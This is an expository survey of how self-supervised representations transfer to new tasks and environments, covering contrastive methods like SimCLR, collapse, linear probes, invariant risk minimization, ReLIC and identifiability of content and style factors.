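# Invariance and the transfer of self-supervised representations to new tasks and environments

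## What it means for a self-supervised representation to transfer

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. Supervised training needs pairs, such as a photograph and the word "cat", while self-supervised training derives a pretext task from the raw data, such as recognising that two altered copies came from the same photograph. The purpose of the pretext task is to produce an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the representation, that makes other problems easier to solve. A labelled problem that comes up later is called a downstream task. A representation transfers if it is useful for downstream tasks, or kinds of data, that were not part of its training.

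Self-supervised learning is attractive because it avoids the cost of labelling data by hand. Nozawa and Sato (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning*, mention encoders trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which would be very expensive to label. They also note that nobody knows whether there is a universal label-free objective whose minimiser is sure to do well downstream. Guarantees exist for particular settings, but each relies on an assumption that links the pretext task to the downstream tasks. The most studied of these assumptions is invariance, which requires that harmless changes to an input leave its representation unchanged.

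### Two views of one input

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a typical method for images. SimCLR makes two copies of each image and randomly alters each one by cropping, colour distortion and blur. These alterations are called augmentations, and each altered copy is called a view. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and training pushes the encoder to give both the same representation, on the idea that a cropped, tinted picture of a dog still shows a dog.

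A model trained only for agreement can satisfy its objective by outputting the same vector for every input, a useless solution known as collapse. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace this observation back to Becker and Hinton, who trained two small networks to agree about neighbouring patches of a stereo image. Penalising the squared difference between the outputs usually made both networks output a constant. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, all the representations lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The families of self-supervised methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse.

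Contrastive methods compare each positive pair with views of other inputs, the negatives. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ maps each view to a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head $q$, maps that to a vector $z = q(f(x))$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

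where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, and $k$ runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would pick the true partner $j$ out of all the candidates. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same score, so its loss sticks at $\log(2N-1)$. With the largest batch that Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 images, each pair competes against 16,382 negatives. After training they throw the projection head away and keep $f$.

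This is a form of the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) devised in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. They proved that the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the loss, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared (how much knowing one reveals about the other). This bound made InfoNCE a popular estimator of mutual information and suggested that mutual information might explain why the features are useful. That explanation has not held up well. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator, and that a small correction to the loss makes the estimates accurate but does not improve performance on downstream tasks.

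Non-contrastive methods do not use negatives. Barlow Twins computes the correlations, over a batch, between the output coordinates of one view and those of the other, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity, so that matching coordinates agree and different coordinates are uncorrelated. VICReg minimizes the sum of a squared distance between the outputs of the two views, a penalty on any coordinate whose spread falls below a threshold, and a penalty on correlated coordinates. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) uses the term self-distillation for a further group that includes BYOL, SimSiam and DINO. In these methods, one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy, with that output treated as a fixed target. The collapsed solution is still a minimum of the loss in methods such as BYOL and SimSiam, but the encoders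 they produce are competitive in practice.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures relax "the same representation" to "a predictable one". The loss, as *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes it, is

$$\lVert p(f(x_c)) - \mathrm{sg}(f(x_t)) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_c$ is a context (say, one part of an image), $x_t$ is a target (another part), $p$ is a small predictor network, and sg marks the target as a constant during the weight update. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, use the term broadly, for any method that predicts one view's representation from another's while keeping the representations from degenerating. Most methods rely on a patchwork of tricks for that second part. Balestriero and LeCun replace the tricks with a single penalty that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with equal spread in every direction. Collapse remains a live problem all the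 same: De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, still describe these architectures as prone to it, with mostly empirical remedies.

### Testing a frozen encoder

To find out what a representation is useful for, researchers usually freeze the encoder, compute the representation of each labelled example, and train a small predictor, called a probe, on these representations. The most common probe is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights. It tends to reach higher accuracy, but some of that accuracy comes from the extra training, so the theory of transfer deals mostly with frozen encoders.

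On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe on SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy in 2020, matching a ResNet-50 network trained on the labels. Balestriero and LeCun reported 79% in November 2025 with a larger network of a newer design. These accuracies depend on the probe as well as the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues tested a speech encoder with probes that identified which of 41 phones, or speech sounds, was spoken. A linear probe was right 64.6% of the time and a probe with one hidden layer 72.5%, against 74.6% for a network trained end to end on the labels. Much of the information the linear probe missed was therefore in the representation, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

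### The question in symbols

Four ingredients are enough to state the problem. There is an encoder $f$. There is a probe class $G$, the set of functions a probe may come from: linear functions, small neural networks, or any function at all. There is a family of tasks $T$, where each task $t$ assigns a correct label $y_t(x)$ to every input $x$. And there is a set of environments $E$, where each environment $e$ (photographs, say, or sketches) is a probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs. The error of a probe $g$ on task $t$ in environment $e$ is

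$$\mathrm{err}_{t,e}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim P_e}\left[\, g(f(x)) \neq y_t(x) \,\right].$$

When the label depends only on the input, a change of environment changes which inputs appear but not their correct labels. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Environments can also differ in the correct label for the same input, which is a harder case.

Transfer here can mean using a representation for a new task in the same environment or for the same task in a new environment. In the first case, the images are of the same kind but must be classified differently. The new task has its own labels, so it gets its own probe. In the second case, a classifier trained on photographs might have to handle sketches. Often there are no labelled sketches, so the probe trained on photographs must work on sketches unchanged. This is a stronger requirement than the existence of a good probe for each environment,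 since the two probes might be different functions.

*Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) defines a weak and a strong version of success. An encoder is population optimal if, for every task in the family, the probe class contains a probe with no error, though finding that probe might take unlimited labelled data. An encoder is sample optimal if it is population optimal and also minimizes, for every $n$, the expected error of probes fitted to $n$ labelled examples. This error is measured for the worst task in the family and the worst choice among probes that fit the examples equally well.

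The gap between the two standards is large in practice. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) compared 169 pretrained encoders on ImageNet. With all the training labels, an encoder trained with SwAV reached 76% accuracy and one trained with MSN reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, SwAV's accuracy fell to 37% and MSN's to 63%. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, but it does show that which representation transfers best depends on how many labels are available. The study also found that most of the remaining error in modern encoders comes from fitting probes to finite data, whereas the lack of a good linear probe used to be the larger problem.

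### Four figures and three tasks

These distinctions are easy to check by hand in a world of four equally likely figures: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. The Shape task separates circles from squares, the Colour task separates red from blue, and the Match task separates the red circle and the blue square from the other two figures.

The variable $s$ is $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, and $c$ is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The label for match is the product $sc$. An encoder might output nothing useful, $s$ alone, or the pair $(s, c)$. The best accuracy any probe can reach is as follows.

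| Output of the encoder | Shape | Colour | Match, linear probe | Match, any probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| shape, $s$ | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| shape and colour, $(s, c)$ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

A linear probe on $(s, c)$ reaches at most 75% accuracy because it must misclassify at least one of the four figures. The probe computes a score $as + bc + k$ and predicts "match" when the score is positive. The scores of the red circle and the blue square add up to $2k$, and so do the scores of the other two figures. Classifying all four correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The probe therefore fails even though the representation contains all the information about the figure.

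The same figures can illustrate a change of environment. Suppose that in one environment 45% of the figures are red circles, 45% are blue squares, 5% are red squares and 5% are blue circles. A probe that answers "circle" for red figures and "square" for blue ones is right 90% of the time. When the four kinds are equally likely again, it is right half the time, although no figure's shape or label has changed.

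### Why some assumption is unavoidable

If an encoder maps two inputs to the same vector and a task gives them different labels, every probe will mislabel at least one of them, because a probe receives only the vector. For example, if an encoder outputs only shape, and shape is unrelated to colour, no probe can predict colour better than chance, however many labelled examples it is trained on. For any encoder that maps different inputs to the same vector, there is therefore some task on which no probe can label every input correctly.

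An encoder that copies its input merges nothing, so for every task some function of its output gives the right label. But the raw pixels already had that property. Pretraining is supposed to reduce the number of labels a learner needs, and copying the input does not do this. There are 16 ways to give yes-or-no labels to the four figures. If all 16 are possible tasks, a learner that knows the labels of three figures still has two candidates left, which differ only on the fourth, and unlabelled data cannot determine which is right. A useful guarantee must therefore narrow the family $T$ in a way that the pretext task reflects.

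Balestriero and LeCun try to stay neutral about the downstream tasks when they argue for the isotropic Gaussian. They compare two sets of representations with the same span and total variance, one with its variance spread evenly across directions and one with it spread unevenly. Their argument is that there is always some task on which a regularised linear probe is more biased with the uneven set. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) objects that this holds only in the worst case over all tasks, and that natural tasks have structure which uneven representations can exploit. The objection seems right, because the task on which the uneven set does worse may be one that nobody will ever want solved.

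Invariance narrows $T$ by admitting only tasks whose labels the augmentations never change. If the augmentation repaints a figure red or blue at random, four of the 16 labellings remain: all yes, all no, circles only, and squares only. An encoder that outputs shape is then sufficient for every admissible task, and one labelled circle and one labelled square are enough to identify the task for figures of both colours. However, $T$ no longer includes the colour and match tasks.

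The choice of augmentation therefore carries an assumption about the tasks. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) proves that a suitable augmentation can lead training to any target representation, so the theorem cannot determine which augmentation to use. People choose one based on what they know about the tasks, and they can choose badly. Nozawa and Sato point out that a half-turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, note that an encoder trained on face images with altered colours might keep the smile and lose the hair colour. Much of the theory accordingly splits the hidden factors behind an input into content, which the augmentation preserves, and style, which it may change.

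Leaving out an augmentation can also make a representation worse. Chen and colleagues (2020) found that crops of the same photograph have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour histogram and learn little else. Stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

The discussion so far does not cover new environments. Karakasis and Saad note that a factor that is stable across views may vary across environments, and they consider it an open problem whether stability across views can stand in for stability across environments. In the example of the four figures, if cropping is the only augmentation, both views of a red circle are red, so colour is perfectly stable across views. Yet colour predicted shape with 90% accuracy in the lopsided environment and 50% outside it. Repainting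 the figures as an augmentation would have removed colour, but only someone who already suspected that colour was likely to shift would have thought to do it.

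## The causal account: content, style and invariant prediction

In the lopsided environment of the four figures, 90% of the red figures are circles, so a red figure is probably a circle. But if someone repaints every figure red, half of them are still squares. Causal theory separates observing a variable from setting it, and marks the setting with the operator *do*:

$$p(\text{circle} \mid \text{red}) = 0.9, \qquad p^{do(\text{red})}(\text{circle}) = 0.5.$$

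An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. A change of environment, such as a new camera or season, often acts like an unplanned intervention, so a relation that stays the same under interventions is a good candidate to hold in new environments. Researchers who take the causal view treat augmentations as deliberate interventions and look for representations whose relation to the labels stays the same under them.

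### Stable relations point to causes

Economists discussed the underlying property of causes in the 1940s under the name of autonomy. Take a target variable $Y$ and all of its direct causes. Experimenters may disturb any variable except $Y$ itself, and the distribution of $Y$ given those causes stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a method for finding causes. In the linear case they assume

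$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $X^e$ holds the measured variables in environment $e$ and the coefficients $\gamma$ are the same in every environment. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ also has the same distribution everywhere, and it is independent of the variables with non-zero coefficients. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this as long as no intervention acts on $Y$.

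The method then tests each set of variables on data, discards every set whose relation to $Y$ differs between environments, and keeps the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied far more when experimenters had knocked out other genes than when they had not. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene remained a possible cause. The test needs environments that differ. If they are all identical and the data are Gaussian, every set of variables passes.

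Peters and colleagues choose among variables that somebody has already measured. For a photograph those variables are pixels, and no single pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the variables too. Their motivating case is a set of photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels in deserts, so that a classifier can succeed by recognising the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. A numerical version has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$:

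$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ has coefficient 1, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.976 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. In both environments $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much more accurately than $X_1$ does, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies almost entirely on $X_2$. Its error can grow without bound if an intervention sets the value of $X_2$.

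Arjovsky and colleagues say that a representation elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given a value of the representation is the same in all environments where that value occurs. Invariant risk minimization looks for the most accurate predictor that meets this condition. The practical version adds a penalty that is zero only if rescaling the predictor's output would not lower the error in any environment.

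"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The method reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A classifier that recognized every digit and ignored colour would reach 75%.

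The guarantee covers only linear representations, although the method can be used with nonlinear ones, and it can require many environments. A rank-one representation of 100 inputs, for example, needs more than 199. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a nonlinear version and could not. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) seeks one, while *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) criticize the method itself.

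Invariant risk minimization also needs labels and data already sorted into environments, and pretraining normally has neither. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the principle to unlabelled data. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that their method is meant to discover invariances that nobody specified, whereas data augmentation imposes known ones.

### From the causal graph to a loss

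*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) brings invariant prediction to self-supervised learning with a method called ReLIC. The paper starts from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Hidden content $C$ and hidden style $S$ both have arrows to the input $X$, and content also has an arrow to the label $Y_t$ of each downstream task $t$. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animal are content, and the background, lighting and camera lens are style.

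The assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Style has no arrow to the labels, and no path connects content with style, so the two are independent. Independence is doubtful for cows and grass. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lets an unobserved common cause link content and style, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes a model in which content causes style, where training can still recover the content under further conditions. The central equation of ReLIC survives such links, because it concerns interventions on style:

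$$p^{do(S=s)}(Y_t \mid C) \ \text{ is the same for every style } s.$$

Once the content is known, in other words, changing the style tells nobody anything more about the label. Content would therefore be an ideal representation, but nobody observes it, and the labels are unknown during pretraining. Mitrovic and colleagues replace the content with the encoder's output $f(X)$, the unknown labels with a pretext label $Y^R$, and the interventions on style with augmentations $a_i$:

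$$p^{do(a_i)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) = p^{do(a_j)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) \quad \text{for all augmentations } a_i, a_j.$$

The augmentations cover only some styles, since no crop or colour change turns a photograph into an origami figure. Mitrovic and colleagues also concede in a footnote that content and style are not known beforehand, so the choice of augmentations implicitly decides which is which. The graph therefore describes the data much less than it seems to. Content is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and the real assumption is that the labels depend only on that content.

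For the pretext label, ReLIC gives image $i$ in a batch the label $i$, so that the task is to recognise which image a view came from. The encoder and a projection head $g$ define the probability of each answer:

$$p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = j \mid f(x_i)) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle g(f(x_i^{a_l})),\, g(h(x_j^{a_k}))\rangle}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $x_i^{a_l}$ is image $i$ after augmentation $a_l$, the pair $a_{lk}$ is the two augmentations applied to the two sides, and $h$ is either $f$ or a slowly updated copy of it, a target network. The loss is

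$$-\sum_i \sum_{a_{lk}} \log p^{do(a_{lk})}(Y^R = i \mid f(x_i)) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{a_{lk},\,a_{qt}} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{do(a_{lk})},\, p^{do(a_{qt})}\right).$$

The left-hand sum is a contrastive loss of the kind SimCLR uses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the KL term.

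A batch of three images shows what the penalty adds. Suppose one view of image 1 gets probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of matching images 1, 2 and 3, and another view gets 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The contrastive loss depends only on the probability of the correct match, so it is 0.36 for both views even though their probabilities for images 2 and 3 differ. The KL term measures that difference, and here it is 0.07. To reduce it, training must bring the two views' similarities to each of the other images closer together.

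### Refinements and the theorem

Mitrovic and colleagues use the idea of a refinement to explain why learning to recognise individual images helps with tasks such as telling cats from dogs. A labelling divides a dataset into classes. One labelling refines another if each of its classes lies entirely inside a class of the other, as dog and cat breeds lie inside "dog" and "cat". One labelling can refine several tasks at once. For example, if one task separates aquatic from non-aquatic things and another separates animals from everything else, the four combinations refine both. The contrastive pretext task gives every image its own class, which is the finest possible labelling, so it refines every way of labelling the dataset.

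Theorem 1 concerns a pretext label $Y^R$ that refines all the downstream tasks. If the relation between $f(X)$ and $Y^R$ is the same under every intervention on style, then so is the relation between $f(X)$ and each downstream label:

$$p^{do(s)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) \text{ is the same for all } s \;\Rightarrow\; p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) \text{ is the same for all } s.$$

The proof adds up the fine classes:

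$$p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) = \sum_r p(Y_t \mid Y^R = r)\; p^{do(s)}(Y^R = r \mid f(X)).$$

The factor $p(Y_t \mid Y^R = r)$ does not depend on style, because a poodle is a dog whatever the lighting. The other factor does not depend on style by assumption, so neither does the sum. For example, a representation that gives probabilities of 0.5 for poodle, 0.3 for beagle and 0.2 for Siamese cat gives 0.8 for dog. If converting the picture to greyscale does not change the three probabilities, it does not change the 0.8 either.

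### How much the theorem secures

Mitrovic and colleagues conclude that such a representation "generalizes" to the downstream tasks, but their theorem doesn't guarantee useful accuracy, because a constant representation also meets its condition. With a constant representation, the probability of each class is its overall frequency, which no change of style affects. The relation between representation and class is therefore stable, but no probe can do better than guessing without seeing the input. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed the same problem with their own criterion, which a representation that is always zero can satisfy.

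The information must therefore come from the contrastive term, which keeps the encoder from collapsing. But that term rewards any feature that tells images apart and survives the augmentations, whether or not a downstream task will need it.

An encoder that copies its input also satisfies invariant prediction. In the world of the four figures it outputs $(s, c)$, which determines the shape whatever the figure's colour. Invariant prediction is thus a weaker property than invariance of the encoder, which would require dropping $c$. The difference matters in practice because a probe trained on a few examples from the lopsided environment might still use $c$. ReLIC's penalty is stricter than the theorem's condition because it directly compares the predictions for two views, which pushes their representations together.

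The condition is sufficient, but Mitrovic and colleagues do not say that it is necessary, and for a given set of tasks it need not be. Suppose the figures are also large or small, with $v = +1$ or $-1$, the pretext label is shape and size together, and Shape is the only downstream task. An encoder that outputs $(s, vc)$ identifies the shape in any colour, so it is perfect for the task. But a second coordinate of $+1$ means "large" for a red figure and "small" for a blue one, so the relation between the encoder's output and the pretext label changes with colour, and the encoder fails the theorem's condition.

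The proof also assumes that augmentations never change a label. If a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, the label "image number 12" no longer determines the digit, and $p(Y_t \mid Y^R)$ varies with style. Image numbers refine every task only on the images in the dataset. A new photograph has no number, so extending the result to unseen images needs a separate argument. Mitrovic and colleagues argue that a strong enough penalty reduces the spread of the representations, and then apply an existing bound for contrastive learning. Their argument treats all pairs of images as equally likely to have overlapping views, which is unrealistic, since views of two stingrays are more likely to overlap than views of a stingray and a bus.

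Mitrovic and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee invariance. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *ArCL*. In their example, the input has two coordinates, the label depends only on the sign of the first, and the augmentation multiplies the second by a random number from a normal distribution. The average squared distance between the representations of two views can be arbitrarily small while the error still differs by a fixed amount between two values of the multiplier. For instance, the encoder might fail only when the second coordinate is almost zero. Random multipliers rarely produce such inputs, but almost all inputs are like this in an environment whose multiplier is nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore train on the two views of each input that are farthest apart. ReLIC's penalty is also an average over sampled augmentations,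 so a small but non-zero value does not rule out the same failure.

### The experiments of 2020

Mitrovic and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then fitted a linear probe. They tested the probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs and, without further training, on two variant datasets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The ImageNet-C score is the error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better.

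| ResNet-50 encoder | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5% | 63.9% | 76.7 |
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 81.7% | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 77.4% | 76.4 |
| BYOL (with target network) | 74.3% | 77.0% | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with target network | 74.8% | 76.2% | 70.8 |

On ordinary photographs, ReLIC beats SimCLR by one point. Augmentations mattered more, since SwAV reached 70.1% with SimCLR's augmentations and 75.3% with stronger ones. Under corruption, ReLIC's advantage over SimCLR is much larger, at 11 points. It was about as large for Gaussian noise (an error of 67.8 against 79.4), which no augmentation imitated, as for brightness (60.2 against 71.5), which one did. This suggests that the robustness spread beyond the simulated styles. But ReLIC with a target network beats BYOL by only 1.5 points under corruption. Some of the advantage over SimCLR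 may also come from the projection head, which Mitrovic and colleagues tuned and made deeper than SimCLR's.

On ImageNet-R, ReLIC did better than SimCLR and far worse than the supervised network, though the size of the second gap is uncertain. The supervised network's reported error of 63.9% implies an accuracy of 36.1%, but *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) puts its accuracy at 24.0%, while giving the same figures for the self-supervised encoders. By that figure, ReLIC, at 23.8%, almost matched the supervised network. A difference in scoring could explain the conflict, since choosing among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R is easier than choosing among all 1,000 in ImageNet.

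The most direct test of the penalty used Atari games. Mitrovic and colleagues gave an existing game-playing agent the output of a second encoder, which they trained only with a self-supervised loss. In this test, ReLIC and SimCLR shared an implementation without a projection head. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the median score over 57 games was 832 with ReLIC and 593 with SimCLR. The agent beat the human score in 51 games with ReLIC and in 49 with SimCLR. With CURL, a contrastive method designed for such agents, the median was 820 and the agent also beat the human score in 49 games. CURL scored higher than ReLIC at the 40th percentile.

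### ReLICv2 and later tests of the penalty

Tomasev and colleagues extended the method to ReLICv2, keeping the loss but changing the views. They chose to treat the background of an image as style, so pretraining sometimes removes it, using a network they trained without labels to find the foreground. Each image also yields four large views and two small ones instead of a single pair. A linear probe on a ResNet-50 reached 77.1% on ImageNet, against 76.5% for the supervised network with the same augmentations. On seven of 11 other image datasets, a linear probe on ReLICv2 was the best of those compared.

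Most of the gain seems to come from the views. Removing backgrounds raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.3% when training used two large views, and adding two small views to four large ones raised it by 1.3 points. In shorter runs of 100 passes through the data, SimCLR reached 64.5% and the original ReLIC 61.1%. With the new views and background removal, SimCLR reached 66.2% and ReLICv2 67.5%. Tomasev and colleagues take this as evidence that invariance is crucial. The results show that ReLIC gains more from extra views than SimCLR does, but its invariance penalty did not help without them.

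*Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) reports that a similar penalty, on changes in the representation under transformations, improves performance on downstream tasks and robustness to new disturbances. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) reports that a KL penalty between the predictions for different views also improves generalisation when labels are available.

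Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, added ReLIC's penalty to contrastive training on adversarial inputs, which have tiny changes chosen to raise the loss. They also added a second penalty of the same type for those inputs. Together, the two penalties raised accuracy on the STL-10 image dataset from 69.6% to 72.3%, and accuracy under attack from 46.5% to 47.7%.

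*CoBERL* (2021) gives a less favourable result. It trains game-playing agents with an additional contrastive loss on partly hidden inputs, and scores fell substantially when its developers stopped hiding parts of the inputs to match ReLIC's set-up as closely as possible.

Even where ReLIC's loss works well, its success is weak evidence for the causal graph, because the same loss can be derived without dividing the data into content and style. *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies* (2022) derives it, including the KL penalty, from a classifier that infers whether two views share an identity. In this derivation, the KL term measures how much confidence to place in that inference.

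## Recovering the hidden factors behind the data

ReLIC's theorem holds even for an encoder that gives every input the same output, so it cannot explain why a representation is informative. Another branch of theory studies a stronger requirement, that training recovers the hidden factors that produced the data. If training provably does this, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation, statisticians call the factors identifiable. The ambiguity matters for transfer because it determines which probes are sure to work.

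Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent, unlabelled samples cannot determine the hidden factors if an arbitrary nonlinear function turned those factors into observations. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one number for content and one for style. If two images both have content 2, with styles 1 and 2, adding the square of the style to the content gives new "contents" of 3 and 6. This description fits the images equally well, since subtracting the square restores the original. But its content changes with style. A positive pair rules it out, because the two images in a pair must have the same content.

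### Content up to an invertible map

The standard model of learning from such pairs comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Each input is a function of hidden content $C$ and style $S$, and an augmentation changes only the style:

$$x = r(C, S), \qquad \tilde{x} = r(C, \tilde{S}).$$

The rendering function $r$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so an image exactly determines its content and style. Unlike ReLIC's graph, this model lets content cause style, so cows may appear mostly on grass. However, every combination of content and style must be possible. A single augmentation may leave some style factors unchanged, but across all augmentations each style factor must have some chance of changing, and its new value must be able to fall anywhere close to the old one.

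An encoder block-identifies the content if its output is $h(C)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output then holds all the information about content, and nothing about style beyond what the content itself implies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three kinds of training achieve this, given unlimited data, a perfect optimum and the correct number $n_C$ of content factors:

- A generative model with the same structure, fitted until it reproduces the joint distribution of the two views, block-identifies content through the inverse of its learned rendering function.
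- A smooth, invertible encoder does so if the first $n_C$ coordinates of its output agree across views. Invertibility rules out collapse.
- A smooth encoder that need not be invertible, with outputs in the unit cube $(0,1)^{n_C}$, does so if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(f(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger the more evenly the outputs spread. The last result is the closest to practice, because with many negatives InfoNCE behaves like agreement between views plus a reward for entropy.

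The proof of that result first shows that the loss is never negative. The squared difference is at least 0, and the entropy of outputs in the unit cube is at most 0, a value that only the uniform distribution reaches. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then construct an encoder whose loss is 0. It outputs the percentile of the first content factor, the percentile of the second among inputs that share the first, and so on. These percentiles are uniform and do not depend on style. Any other minimiser must also reach 0, so it must give both views the same output and spread its outputs uniformly.

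The output of such an encoder depends only on content. If it changed with some style factor at some point, smoothness would make it change throughout a small region around that point. Augmentation sometimes produces two views in that region with different values of the factor, and their outputs would then differ, which contradicts perfect agreement. The map from content to output must also be invertible, because a smooth map that folded the content over would concentrate outputs near the fold, making their distribution non-uniform.

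Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, using a random neural network to mix five content and five style factors into observations. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE, fitted a nonlinear regression from its output to the true factors, and measured $R^2$, the share of a factor's variation that the regression explains. For content, $R^2$ was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings. For style, it was 0.07 when the factors were independent and every style factor could change, and 0.80 when style depended on content. Part of that rise is harmless, because content alone predicts whatever style it causes. But $R^2$ for style also reached 0.37 in a setting where content factors depended only on each other and style factors only on each other. Content carries no information about style in that setting, so the representation must have encoded some style.

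A harder test used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images built for the study from seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. The position, rotation, colour and lighting of each object are known, and some factors depend on others. For instance, hares tend to match the colour of their surroundings. No augmentation in the test changes an object's class, so class should always count as content. The scores for predicting class from the representation were as follows.

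| Augmentation | $R^2$ for object class |
|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 |
| Large crops | 0.28 |
| Small crops | 0.14 |
| Rotation | 0.33 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 |

When the researchers instead changed the hidden factors directly and picked views to match, the class score was 1.00 in every case. The theory held in the setting it assumed, but ordinary image augmentations often fell outside that setting. Colour distortion creates colour combinations that the rendering process never produces, and any new pattern that survives the distortion can take the place of class in the encoder's eight output coordinates. Crops discarded position, but large enough crops kept the colours of the object and background. Class could be read reliably from the encoder's output only when the augmentations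 varied almost everything else, as SimCLR's results on ImageNet would suggest.

### Why a linear probe gets no guarantee

If an encoder block-identifies the content, a probe that can be any function can undo $h$ and do as well on any task that depends only on content as if it had been given the content directly. A linear probe has no such guarantee. For example, suppose two content factors are spread evenly over a disc and the task is to predict whether the first is positive. The correct boundary is a straight line through the centre. An encoder that rotates each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre turns this line into a spiral. The representation still contains all the content, but if the spiral has enough turns, no linear probe does noticeably better than chance.

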